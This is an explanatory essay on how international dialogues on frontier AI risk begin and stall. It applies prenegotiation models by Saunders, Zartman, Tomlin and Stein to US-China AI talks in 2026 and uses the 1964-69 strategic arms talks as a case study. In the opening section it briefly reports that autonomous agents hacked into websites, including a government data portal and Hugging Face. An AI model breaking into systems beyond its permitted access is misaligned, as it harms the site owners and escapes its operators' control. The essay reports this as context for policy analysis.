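# How international dialogues on frontier AI risk begin, and the stages at which they stall

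## What comes before a negotiation, and who is talking about frontier AI risk

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on artificial intelligence and to open a line on which each could warn the other of an AI incident. They did not agree to negotiate any limit on AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the official Chinese account of the outcomes of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. It says the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and would next do so in November. By contrast, the same list includes a negotiated arrangement to lower tariffs on US$30 billion worth of goods in each direction.

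Governments began to hold talks on the dangers of the most advanced AI in 2023, but the United States and China have not yet reached the stage of negotiation. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The earlier stages still matter, because two governments can hardly negotiate over a danger until they have agreed that it exists and decided who will discuss it.

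### What frontier AI risk covers

"Frontier" AI means the most capable systems of the day, currently large general-purpose models and the agents that run on them. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier AI risk is the danger of severe harm from these systems.

One risk is misuse, where a person uses a capable system to cause harm. The Straits Times cites infrastructure hacking and help with building bioweapons as examples that worry both Washington and Beijing. Another is accident, where a system causes damage that nobody intended, either because of a design fault or because someone gave it work it could not do safely. A third is loss of human control, where a system acts in ways its operators did not choose and cannot readily stop.

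In practice, these categories overlap. In 2026 the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. This could count as an accident or as a small loss of control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treated such episodes as management failures. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he held OpenAI's managers, "not a bunch of agents", responsible for the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools.

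Military use can involve all of these risks. An army may alarm its neighbours by using AI exactly as it intends, and a system that helps choose targets can also fail or get out of control. Governments tend to discuss military use separately because they want to keep the capability and argue mainly about which decisions a human must make.

One state can deal with part of the danger by itself. Treasury Secretary Bessent holds that developers should be liable for what their systems do, and that the laboratories can slow down whenever they want to. A liability law would reach companies within American jurisdiction, but it would do much less about a model trained by a Chinese company, or about a criminal abroad running a model that anyone can download. A government that restrains only its own companies may also expect to lose ground to its rivals. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful'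 China talks on AI, trade* quotes him warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race.

There is also a narrower reason, probably the hardest to answer. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into Chinese infrastructure without anyone having ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026, pointed out that neither capital has a clear way to assure the other that no deliberate attack is under way. Better defences at home would not provide one. The argument also doesn't depend on how dangerous AI will become, which makes it easier to accept for governments that disagree about that. They do disagree. When American technology leaders called for slower development for the sake of safety, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering".

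### Dialogue, prenegotiation and negotiation

A dialogue is an organised exchange of views between states that does not commit them to reaching a binding or detailed agreement. In a negotiation, authorised parties exchange proposals in order to agree on specific commitments. In the textbook *International Negotiation*, Jeong describes trading concessions as a central part of negotiation and observes that parties negotiate because their interests converge as well as conflict.

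*Diplomatic Negotiation*, a Leiden University thesis, describes negotiation as one of many instruments of diplomacy, so a dialogue that never becomes a negotiation has not necessarily failed. It can also cover subjects on which neither side would yet sign an agreement. Before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, told readers not to expect a treaty but urged both governments to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development.

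Prenegotiation begins when one side considers negotiating and ends when both agree to formal talks or one gives up the idea. It consists largely of deciding what the problem is, whether talking is better than acting alone, who should attend and what to leave out. When Bessent met the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, for example, US export controls were not on the agenda for the discussion of AI, according to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. In *Pre-Negotiation Phase* (1984), which is about the Arab-Israeli conflict, Saunders counted negotiation as only the fourth phase of a long process and warned that the earlier phases may take more time and effort. The political scientist Brian Tomlin later divided prenegotiation into five steps, from identifying the problem to setting the parameters of the talks. Talks stall between steps when they lapse, when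 one side suspends them, or when the two sides keep meeting without advancing.

Each activity produces something different. A dialogue usually produces a readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting. Readouts should be read with care, because each government chooses what to include. After Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the Chinese version, published in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi had called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The remarks it attributed to Trump did not mention AI. Washington had not yet published a readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described the meeting.

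In a television interview the next day, Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, compared the two versions and found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese one. The claim that the two leaders agreed on this in Shenzhen therefore rests on one official's description, and they may only have shared an opinion.

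Successful prenegotiation produces an agreed agenda, a list of participants and a rough timetable. Bessent described this kind of work in September 2026 when he said the two sides wanted to discuss protocols so that they could agree on what the leading AI dangers are. A negotiation produces a commitment, which should be specific enough for one party to tell whether the other has kept it.

The Chinese list from September includes both commitments and dialogue. The tariff arrangement is a commitment. So is the two militaries' agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", though the text was not yet finished. The AI Dialogue is only a dialogue. The warning line is harder to classify. Both governments promised to create it, so it goes beyond an exchange of views, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,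 found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the summit, but thought the new working groups were important as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between government officials, like those between Bessent and He in New York. Only Track 1 talks can commit a government, so participants tend to keep to positions their governments have already approved.

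Track 2 dialogues include only private experts, meaning academics, retired officials, and people from companies and think tanks. The Brookings Institution has worked with a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing on AI and international security since October 2019, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). That work began four years before the US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI. Private experts can try out an idea that an official could not raise without seeming to offer it, but no government has to honour what they write.

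Track 1.5 dialogues bring together officials and private experts. The Forum for Cooperation on AI is one such dialogue and includes officials from several governments. It met in July 2026 under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

An observer can't tell from the track how far the talks have got. Ministers can spend a Track 1 meeting exchanging general views, while a Track 2 group can draft the individual clauses of an agreement.

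### The participants

The United States and China matter most, as the two leading AI powers. Bessent's Treasury has led the talks on the American side, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists many other bodies with some role, including the Commerce, Energy and State departments and the National Security Agency. It finds that none of them is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release, or conducting diplomacy with Beijing. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) therefore refers to an "SI Dialogue", which Chinese documents call the "AI Dialogue".

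Bessent's Chinese counterpart has been He Lifeng, who also handles trade. An internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army are also involved, so coordination is a problem in Beijing too. China has meanwhile been building its own institution. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is headquartered in China and does not include the United States.

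International AI summits have given other governments a role. Britain hosted the first in 2023, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next in 2024, and France and India followed in 2025 and 2026. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to bring countries into a "pact" on AI standards. The pact would need agreement from both Washington and Beijing. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates that the two were far apart in November.

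The United Nations offers the widest membership. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), all 193 member states could take part in the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in the summer of 2026, and a scientific panel set up by the UN supplied its first report for the session.

National AI safety and security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. Britain founded its institute in 2023. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Commerce Department. These institutes give governments technical evidence but do not negotiate for them.

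Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China build frontier AI systems and know the most about them. They are not parties to talks between states, though the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, invited AI executives to join their discussions in Évian, France, in 2026.

Much of the shared understanding of the danger comes from scientists. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a global assessment now in its second edition. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, Xu (2026) covered a Washington seminar on that edition for the state-run China Daily and identified the need for stronger international coordination as the central theme.

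### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

The early US-China dates follow Fudan University in Shanghai.

- November 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park, with the United States and China both present.
- November 2023: President Joe Biden and Xi agree near San Francisco to start government talks on AI.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold the first round of those talks in Geneva.
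- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: France hosts an AI summit in Paris.
- February 2026: India hosts an AI summit in New Delhi.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to launch a government dialogue on AI.
- July 2026: The United Nations opens its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.
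- 24 September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington, where they agree on an AI dialogue and a line for incidents.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss AI again.
- December 2026: Britain prepares to take over the presidency of the G20 from the United States.

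## Models of the steps from recognising a problem to agreeing to negotiate

In June 1983 the US State Department's training institute held a conference on how negotiation works and whether anyone can teach it. One speaker, Harold Saunders, who had headed the department's Middle East bureau when Egypt and Israel made peace, thought that theories of negotiation started too late. The political scientist William Zartman and his co-author Maureen Berman, for instance, began with each party's decision to explore negotiating, and Saunders asked what diplomats were supposed to do before that. He reckoned that the parties to the Arab-Israeli conflict had spent almost 30 of the previous 35 years refusing to recognise each other or even to talk.

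Over the next dozen years, several scholars proposed models of this early period. Pantev (2000), in *Negotiating in the Balkans*, compared the models and found no proof that the differences between them had much effect on what negotiators do. The differences do affect how an outsider classifies a set of talks, including whether talks that produced no agreement had failed or had hardly begun.

### What a leader has to decide before committing

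Saunders called his first phase defining the problem. He regarded it as a political act, because how people define a problem begins to determine what they will do about it. His example was Palestine. In the 1940s the problem was that two peoples claimed the same land. Once Israel existed, governments treated it for about twenty years as a conflict between states, with the Palestinians as refugees. At Camp David in 1978 Egypt, Israel and the United States in effect returned to the older view, though Saunders noted that the Israeli government of 1983 did not accept it. The definition also affects who takes part in negotiations, since defining the conflict as one between states excludes Palestinian representatives.

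The commitment to negotiate comes next, and Saunders thought a leader had to reach three judgements before making it.

One step towards agreeing to negotiate is for a leader to conclude that the present situation no longer serves their interests. A party may intensely dislike its position and still wait if it expects to be stronger later. Saunders thought many Palestinians reasoned this way because they believed that Arab numbers would eventually give them the advantage.

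The leader must also believe that a tolerable settlement exists, at least in outline. In May 1974 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, shuttled between Israel and Syria for 35 days to arrange the separation of their armies. More than a week in, reporters on his plane were amazed to hear that he was still discussing principles and had neither a text nor a map. Saunders later admitted that the American team did have a draft. Kissinger withheld it because he wanted the two governments to share a picture of the outcome before they argued over words.

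The remaining judgement is that the balance of forces permits a fair settlement. Syria's President Hafez al-Assad held that the Arabs could not negotiate until they were Israel's military equals. Egypt's President Anwar Sadat did not expect parity for a long time either, but he did not wait for it. After almost a year of weighing European, Soviet, American, oil and military options, he went to war in 1973 with limited aims, chiefly to pull the United States and the Soviet Union into more active diplomacy, and the attack brought negotiation closer.

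Saunders said less about arranging the negotiation, because other writers had covered it. Before negotiation can begin, the parties must agree on objectives and procedures, which can mean months or years of argument over diplomatic code words and the shape of the table.

Saunders based this model on one region, as an official of a government that was acting as mediator. Zartman (2008), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, notes that the model starts with a third party's decision to pursue negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed nuclear weapons without a third party of this kind, and the United States and China have none for AI. The three judgements apply to these cases better than the rest of the model does, because each leader has to make them with or without a mediator.

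### When prenegotiation begins and what it is for

In Zartman's essay on the subject, first published in 1989, prenegotiation begins only when a party that is considering negotiation tells the others so. The parties then move from separate, conflicting solutions towards looking for one together. Prenegotiation ends when they agree to hold formal negotiations or when one side gives up the idea.

Under the strict definition, a government can think about negotiating for years, but nothing has started until it tells someone. Elsewhere in the same essay, Zartman dropped this requirement to communicate and dated the beginning from the moment one side considers a joint solution. The looser definition better reflects how governments work, but the stricter one makes the beginning much easier for outsiders to date.

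He also listed at least seven functions that prenegotiation performs. The most important concern what a government stands to lose. By exchanging information, the parties reduce the risk of entering a negotiation uninformed. Before making a firm commitment, they can estimate what they would lose through concessions, through an agreement and through a failure to agree. Each can also look for signs that the other will reciprocate concessions, which matters because a government has little reason to offer a concession if it expects its rival to give nothing in return.

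Another function is building support at home, which takes time. A government that has told its public for years that the other side is untrustworthy must now prepare people for compromise with it. Zartman thought each side also had a role in strengthening those on the other side who favour an accommodation. Pantev connects this to Robert Putnam's argument that negotiators play two games at once, one abroad and one at home, and need an outcome that can succeed in both. The remaining functions are discarding unpromising solutions, choosing the participants, and building enough trust to change how each side sees the other, sometimes by temporarily pausing hostile acts.

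The Canadian political scientist Janice Stein edited the 1989 book in which Zartman's essay appeared. Zartman saw prenegotiation as the opening phase of negotiation, but Stein considered it a separate process that structures the later negotiation. According to Pantev, she found in her case studies that prenegotiation always framed the problem and set limits on what followed. It also identified the participants, and in at least half the cases it specified the agenda. Even parties with only a rough agenda had reduced their uncertainty by establishing what they would not discuss. American and Chinese officials did something similar in September 2026 when they left export controls out of their discussion of AI.

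Whether prenegotiation is a phase of negotiation or a separate process affects how one judges talks that go no further. On Zartman's view they are a negotiation that broke off early, while on Stein's they may have achieved part of their purpose, for example by showing each government which subjects the other refuses to discuss.

In Jay Rothman's 1990 model, senior representatives of both sides first frame the conflict together, then invent cooperative ways of dealing with its central parts, and then structure the formal talks. The model reads more like a workshop programme than a description of how governments usually behave. It requires both sides to take part from the start, whereas Saunders and Zartman both allow for a long period in which only one side is interested.

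Raymond Cohen defined prenegotiation more narrowly, as the preliminary contacts that prepare for a negotiation the parties have already agreed to hold. These contacts let negotiators get to know one another and avoid surprises later.

### Tomlin's five steps

Brian Tomlin's chapter in the same 1989 book concerned the decision to negotiate free trade in North America. In his model, a government starts by identifying the problem. Something changes how it values the possible outcomes, and it adds negotiation to its options. It then searches among those options, perhaps for a long time, until it prefers negotiation, at least for the moment.

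With that choice, the government commits to negotiating, and its officials begin to work out what the talks should cover. They draw up broader and narrower versions of the possible talks and find out what their own agencies want before considering what the other side wants. Everything up to this point can happen inside one government.

For mutual agreement to negotiate, one party signals that it wants to talk, and both must then decide to pursue a negotiated solution. The last step is to set the parameters, such as the scope of the talks. The parties can start formal talks without settling every parameter, in which case this step overlaps with the start of the negotiation.

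Tomlin called the events that move the parties from one step to the next "turning points". Zartman had used the term at the 1983 conference, where he described a "moment of seriousness", when both parties realise that they could reach a joint solution. He thought this moment often came before formal negotiations, but could also come after the delegations had been meeting without guarantees between them. An opening ceremony is therefore poor evidence that both sides intend to reach agreement.

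One limitation of Tomlin's case is that the governments were friendly and knew what a trade agreement looked like. Neither had to wonder whether the other was using the talks to gain time for an arms programme. Between rivals, the early steps would probably take longer and leave less evidence, because a government that appears eager to negotiate may look weak.

### Where the models conflict

William Ury, a negotiation specialist at Harvard, heard Saunders speak in 1983 and objected to his emphasis on a common definition of the problem. Ury argued that Egypt and Israel had been able to make peace because Egypt defined the problem as sovereignty and Israel defined it as security. Egypt could recover its territory while Israel gained protection. If both had defined the problem as sovereignty, or both as security, they might not have been able to agree.

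This is a good objection, but it doesn't refute everything Saunders said. He had asked for a definition common *enough* to ensure that the parties were addressing the same issues, and Egypt and Israel were at least discussing the same land. Stein's cases support Ury on the larger point, since she found that the parties defined a problem early on but did not share a diagnosis of it. Two governments apparently need to agree on the subject of their talks, but not on why it is dangerous or whose fault it is.

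Cohen objected to how scholars decide where prenegotiation begins, warning that the concept loses its analytical focus if it covers everything in the development of a relationship. Saunders had already partly conceded this, saying that critics might fairly accuse him of stretching negotiation theory "beyond the breaking point".

The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests shows how hard it is to date the start of prenegotiation. Talks between American, British and Soviet representatives started, stalled and stopped for several years from the late 1950s. But Laue's *Getting to the Table* (1992) quotes a study by Griffiths that dates the final prenegotiation from the end of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, which makes it nine months long. Someone who included the earlier attempts would count several years, and could cite the same treaty as evidence that prenegotiation takes a very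 long time.

Cohen's own definition solves this by leaving out all contacts between governments that never agreed to negotiate, but those are the cases that would show why talks stop early.

Stein was confident that defining a problem and searching for options came first, but was less sure where the commitment to negotiate belonged in the sequence. When leaders see negotiation itself as risky, with potentially large losses, they try to reduce their uncertainty before anything else, and this need determines the order of the steps. A president might insist on knowing the agenda before committing to talks, whereas Tomlin's sequence puts the agenda last.

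Zartman and Berman accepted such departures. They warned that the boundaries between phases are blurred, that the work of one phase continues during the next, and that parties may do well to go back if they find they are badly prepared. This is sensible advice for negotiators, but it makes the model harder to test because almost any sequence of events would fit it.

### A scale for comparing talks

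Tomlin's five steps are the most useful common scale for talks on frontier AI. Unlike Saunders's broader phases, they separate what one government decides alone from what two governments decide together. They also begin early enough to include talks that never produced an agreement to negotiate. Saunders argued that it matters where a process stands because a diplomat who misjudges this may use the wrong instruments. For instance, exchanging draft clauses will not help much when one side has yet to decide that it wants an agreement.

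| Step | What completes it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | At least one government adds negotiation to the options it is considering | A senior official or government paper describes a danger that the state cannot handle alone and raises talks as a possible response |
| Searching for options | That government compares negotiation with the alternatives and comes to prefer it | Policy reviews, budget requests or legislative hearings that weigh talks against acting alone; later, declassified papers |
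| One side's commitment to negotiate | That government decides what it wants to negotiate about and tells the other side | A leader or authorised minister offers talks aimed at specific commitments |
| Mutual agreement to negotiate | Both governments agree to seek a negotiated solution | Matching statements from both capitals that they will negotiate on a named subject |
| Setting the parameters | The parties settle enough of the arrangements for formal talks to open | A date and place, named delegations and an agenda, followed by an opening session |

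Evidence of mutual agreement has to come from both governments, so Treasury Secretary Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about military AI would not be enough by itself. An agreement to exchange views does not complete this step either, because a dialogue can take place at any point on the scale. Two governments may hold one for years without either deciding to seek an agreement.

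Laue's list of what a meeting needs is a helpful check on the parameters. It includes someone with the standing to convene the parties, a location, a time frame, participants, procedures, issues and a means of communication. It also covers the participants' relationships to one another and the values underlying the process. Governments usually announce the place and date first, and may leave the procedures vague or keep them secret until the delegations have met.

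The search for options leaves the least public evidence because most of it consists of officials writing to other officials. If the public record of a recent case shows no search, that is only weak evidence that none took place. Stein's findings also cast doubt on the order of the steps, so evidence of a later step does not prove that a government completed the earlier ones.

A stall, meaning a failure to reach the next step, takes one of three forms. In a *lapse*, the parties stop meeting, though neither has announced an end to the talks. In a *suspension*, one side halts the talks, usually giving a reason and sometimes a condition for resuming. A suspension also makes it clear which government must act to restart the talks. In *repetition*, meetings continue without any advance. This form is the hardest to recognise because each meeting produces a photograph and a statement and so looks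 like progress.

The scale measures only movement towards negotiation. Pantev thought it was a mistake to expect a formal commitment in this early period, and preferred to treat it as a chance to learn about the other side and form personal relationships. Talks that stall early may therefore still have been worth holding.

### The strategic arms talks, 1964 to 1969

The talks that led to the first limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons passed through all five steps and stalled twice. American archives contain enough of the correspondence to date most of the turning points.

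Before 1964, the two governments had dealt with these weapons as part of sweeping plans for general disarmament, which failed to restrain them. In January 1964, the United States proposed treating them separately. According to Russian Life (2007), it suggested at a disarmament committee in Geneva that the two sides "explore a verified freeze" of their strategic nuclear forces. The freeze would have covered both offensive weapons and defences against them. On the day the committee reconvened, Johnson (1964) told the public in *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* that agreement on controlling and reducing weapons was "not impossible".

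With this, the American side had finished identifying the problem. Because the offer was public, it also looks like a commitment to negotiate. But the government had not yet worked out what it was offering. In June 1964 senior officials from several agencies met to discuss how to verify the freeze, and the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Actions* lists four issues they had not resolved: which controls to apply to launchers, how far to restrict research and prototype testing, which defensive systems to include, and whether spot inspections would need aerial surveillance. The government was still searching for options months after the offer, which is the reverse of Tomlin's order and supports Stein's doubts.

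The Soviet government did not take up the freeze. The war in Vietnam damaged relations generally from 1965, but according to the State Department's Office of the Historian, American embassy staff in Moscow saw a "controlled" freeze in relations, with exceptions where Soviet interests required them. The two countries still completed a treaty on outer space, for example. Bad relations alone therefore can't explain why they had no talks on strategic arms.

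Missile defence gave the United States and the Soviet Union a more pressing reason to talk. By 1966 the Soviet Union had begun to deploy antiballistic missiles (ABMs) around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads. Such a system can look threatening even though it is defensive. An opponent that fears its missiles will no longer get through may build more, and the first country may then respond.

The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced the Soviet deployment of missile defences in November 1966, when the United States was considering a system of its own. According to its internal history of the Johnson years, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that Washington should first try to agree on a limit with Moscow. In his State of the Union message on 10 January 1967, Johnson said that defences would be unnecessary if the two countries could curb the arms race. He requested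 money for a limited system in case they could not. That completed the American search for options, and Johnson now preferred negotiation.

His commitment followed within weeks. On 27 January the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, delivered a personal message from Johnson to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposing talks, in Geneva or elsewhere, on a stable balance of forces that each side could verify as far as possible by its own national means. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had already raised the possibility of limits in December. On 18 January he passed on a message that Moscow would consider defensive systems if the talks also dealt with offensive ones, and Johnson accepted this condition.

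Even so, the two governments did not agree on what the problem was. Americans worried that defences would drive the arms race, but Kosygin told a press conference in London on 9 February that a defensive system was "not a cause of the arms race" and would save lives. The agency's historians concluded that he did not appear to understand the danger, though he may equally have understood the American argument and rejected it. On 1 March the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave Thompson a statement accusing the United States of invoking "stability" to preserve the existing strategic situation.

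Kosygin replied formally on 28 February that he was prepared to exchange views on both kinds of system, and he did not rule out special meetings in future. This fell short of an agreement to negotiate. He set no date or aim, and no talks followed.

Instead, the process stalled by repetition for sixteen months. In June 1967 Johnson and Kosygin met at short notice in Glassboro, New Jersey, while Kosygin was in the United States for a UN session on the Middle East. Johnson pressed him to begin arms control talks. Kosygin doubted that talks could accomplish much during the conflicts in the Middle East and Vietnam and wanted to deal with those first, an instance of linkage between separate disputes. Johnson told the former president Dwight Eisenhower that the meeting had been "just largely conversation". Contacts continued through the rest of the year, and Thompson summed up his first year back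 in Moscow as "no hits, no runs, and I hope no errors". Both countries kept arming. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* notes that the United States decided to develop a missile that could deliver several warheads to different targets.

A different negotiation helped end this stall. The United States and the Soviet Union were seeking support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would bar other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and many of those countries wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament in return. On 2 May 1968, during the UN debate on the treaty, Johnson proposed that the two governments announce bilateral negotiations on limiting offensive and defensive missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* covers the rest of the exchange. Kosygin replied on 21 June that he hoped for a more concrete exchange of views "before long". Johnson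 wrote back the next day suggesting a joint announcement on 1 July, when the treaty would open for signature, and Kosygin accepted on 27 June.

The two leaders made their statements on 1 July as planned. This time both governments had publicly confirmed a purpose, to discuss limiting and reducing strategic weapons. They had reached mutual agreement to negotiate, although nothing in the record suggests that they had settled their argument about defences. Their agreement to cover both offence and defence allowed for two different views of the danger, much as Ury would have expected.

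Setting the parameters of the talks took most of the summer. On 19 August the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad in early October. The next day Kosygin proposed that special delegations begin the arms talks in Geneva on 30 September. American Foreign Relations attributes the proposal to start on 30 September to Gromyko and dates it to late June, but the State Department's summary of the diplomatic documents is more reliable on this point. The White House planned to announce the summit on 21 August.

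On 20 August Soviet and allied forces invaded Czechoslovakia. Johnson's defence secretary, Clark Clifford, had warned him in late July that this might happen and advised against rushing to meet Kosygin. Johnson postponed both the announcement and the talks. This turned the stall into a suspension, imposed by the American side at the last step before negotiation.

Johnson soon tried to reverse it. From September his officials sounded out Dobrynin about a summit on missiles, and Moscow was willing. Charles Bohlen, a senior State Department specialist on the Soviet Union, warned that people would see such a meeting as condoning the invasion. After Richard Nixon won the November election, his advisers told Soviet officials that he objected to a summit before he took office but was interested in serious talks afterwards. By 11 December the White House had become less keen on a summit.

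The change of president put the two governments at different steps. The Soviet government restated its willingness to talk on 20 January 1969, the day of Nixon's inauguration. Nixon wanted his own officials to study the subject first, so the American government began its search for options again. In October the two governments announced a date, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, almost fifteen months after the invasion.

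Negotiators then needed two and a half years to produce two agreements, one on ABMs and one freezing the number of offensive ballistic missiles. The two countries signed them on 26 May 1972, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Reaching the talks in Helsinki had taken more than twice as long. By Zartman's definition, prenegotiation began with the freeze proposal of January 1964 and ended about four and a half years later, when the two governments agreed to hold talks. Cohen's definition would not allow prenegotiation to start before that agreement, which Kosygin's acceptance completed in June 1968, and all but the first eight weeks of prenegotiation would then fall after the invasion.

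## Why governments agree to talk, and why some do so without intending to negotiate

In early 1967 Lyndon Johnson wanted talks on strategic weapons and Alexei Kosygin was in no hurry, although their countries faced much the same danger. Tomlin's five steps show how far each government had got, but not why a government takes the next step. William Zartman and the social psychologist Dean Pruitt tried to explain that, mostly by studying wars and violent conflicts within states. They focused on leaders who agree to talk because they want a way out of the conflict. The American strategist Fred Iklé had already argued in 1964 that governments sometimes talk for other reasons, and may not want an agreement at all.

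### Ripeness

In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) explains negotiation by its timing. Proposals for settling a conflict have often circulated for years, and the parties take them up only when they can no longer get what they want by themselves. Zartman calls a conflict ripe for negotiation when both sides see themselves in a mutually hurting stalemate and both see a possible way out. In such a stalemate, neither side can escalate to victory, and the deadlock hurts both. Seeing a way out means believing that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one, even if nobody knows yet what the solution is.

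Ripeness is necessary for serious negotiation but not sufficient, because the parties or a mediator must still act on it. A conflict is ripe only if both governments feel trapped, however desperate one of them may be. They need not suffer equally, and Zartman and de Soto point out in *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a handbook for mediators, that they rarely do.

The civil war in El Salvador is an example. In November 1989 the guerrillas launched the largest offensive of the war and entered the capital, but the popular uprising they had hoped for did not follow. The army could neither protect the country's elite nor crush the attack. Both sides had now seen that they could not win by force, and Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, thought this was when negotiation became a serious possibility.

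Ripeness depends on leaders perceiving a deadlock, whether or not one exists. Some critics therefore call the theory circular, because it is easy to infer that a conflict was ripe from the fact that talks began. Zartman replies that researchers can look for separate evidence of ripeness before any talks: casualties and costs, leaders' complaints that things cannot go on, and statements that a deal with the other side is possible. He accepts that the theory cannot predict when a conflict will ripen. His reply is fair, but it makes outsiders rely heavily on leaders' public statements, and a leader who admits to being stuck may weaken his own position.

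Putting more pressure on a government does not always help either. When Iran held American diplomats hostage from 1979, the US government expected pressure to make Iran agree to a settlement. Zartman cites research suggesting that Iran's leaders treated the pressure as a reason to hold out.

### Readiness

Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, considers each party separately and treats its readiness to negotiate as a matter of degree. Readiness rises with the party's motivation to end the conflict and its optimism about reaching an agreement. A party becomes more motivated when it sees that it is not winning, and more so when it sees that it is losing. Costs or risks it finds intolerable also increase its motivation. Pruitt developed the theory using the peace processes in the Middle East, South Africa and Northern Ireland.

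Pressure from powerful third parties can also make a government ready to negotiate, and strong enough pressure can force it into negotiations it expects to fail. But optimism has little effect without motivation. A government that feels no need to end a conflict may take a friendly gesture as a sign of weakness and press harder.

Wagner (1991), in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, distinguishes methods that wait for a ripe moment to start talks from methods that try to change how the parties see each other. In one well-known method of the second kind, devised by the psychologist Charles Osgood, one side makes a small concession on its own and waits for the other to return it. If Pruitt is right, this can backfire against a rival that thinks it is winning.

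Pruitt also holds that a party needs less readiness to enter exploratory talks than to enter full negotiation. This makes his theory more useful than Zartman's for dialogues on AI, which are mostly exploratory. Because readiness is assessed for each party separately, an observer can also ask which government is delaying talks. In early 1967, for example, Johnson was readier than Kosygin, but an observer using Zartman's concept of ripeness could conclude only that the pair was not ripe.

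### Positive interdependence

Two parties are positively interdependent when each needs the other's voluntary help to reach an important goal. Under negative interdependence, each gains by harming the other, and the most either can offer is to stop doing harm. Pruitt suggests that positive interdependence leads to direct and friendlier contact, which makes it easier for optimism to develop. When only one side needs the other's help, both tend to become hostile, because people usually return hostility.

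In an experiment published in 1967, Pruitt showed that the way payoffs are presented can make a difference by itself. Pairs of students repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If both cooperated, each received 12 units, and if both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, that player received 18 and the other nothing. Pruitt presented these payoffs in two ways, each listing what a choice gave to the player making it and to the other player.

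| Choice | Version 1: self / other | Version 2: self / other |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 / 12 | 6 / 6 |
| Defect | 6 / 0 | 12 / −6 |

Both versions give the same payoffs once the two players' choices are added up. But in version 1 a player can do well only through the other's generosity, while in version 2 the largest gain seems to come from hurting the other. Playing for real money, Pruitt's students overwhelmingly cooperated in version 1 and overwhelmingly defected in version 2. These were students rather than ministers, and governments in a real rivalry aren't given a table of payoffs. Still, the result suggests that two governments in the same situation might behave differently depending on how their leaders describe it.

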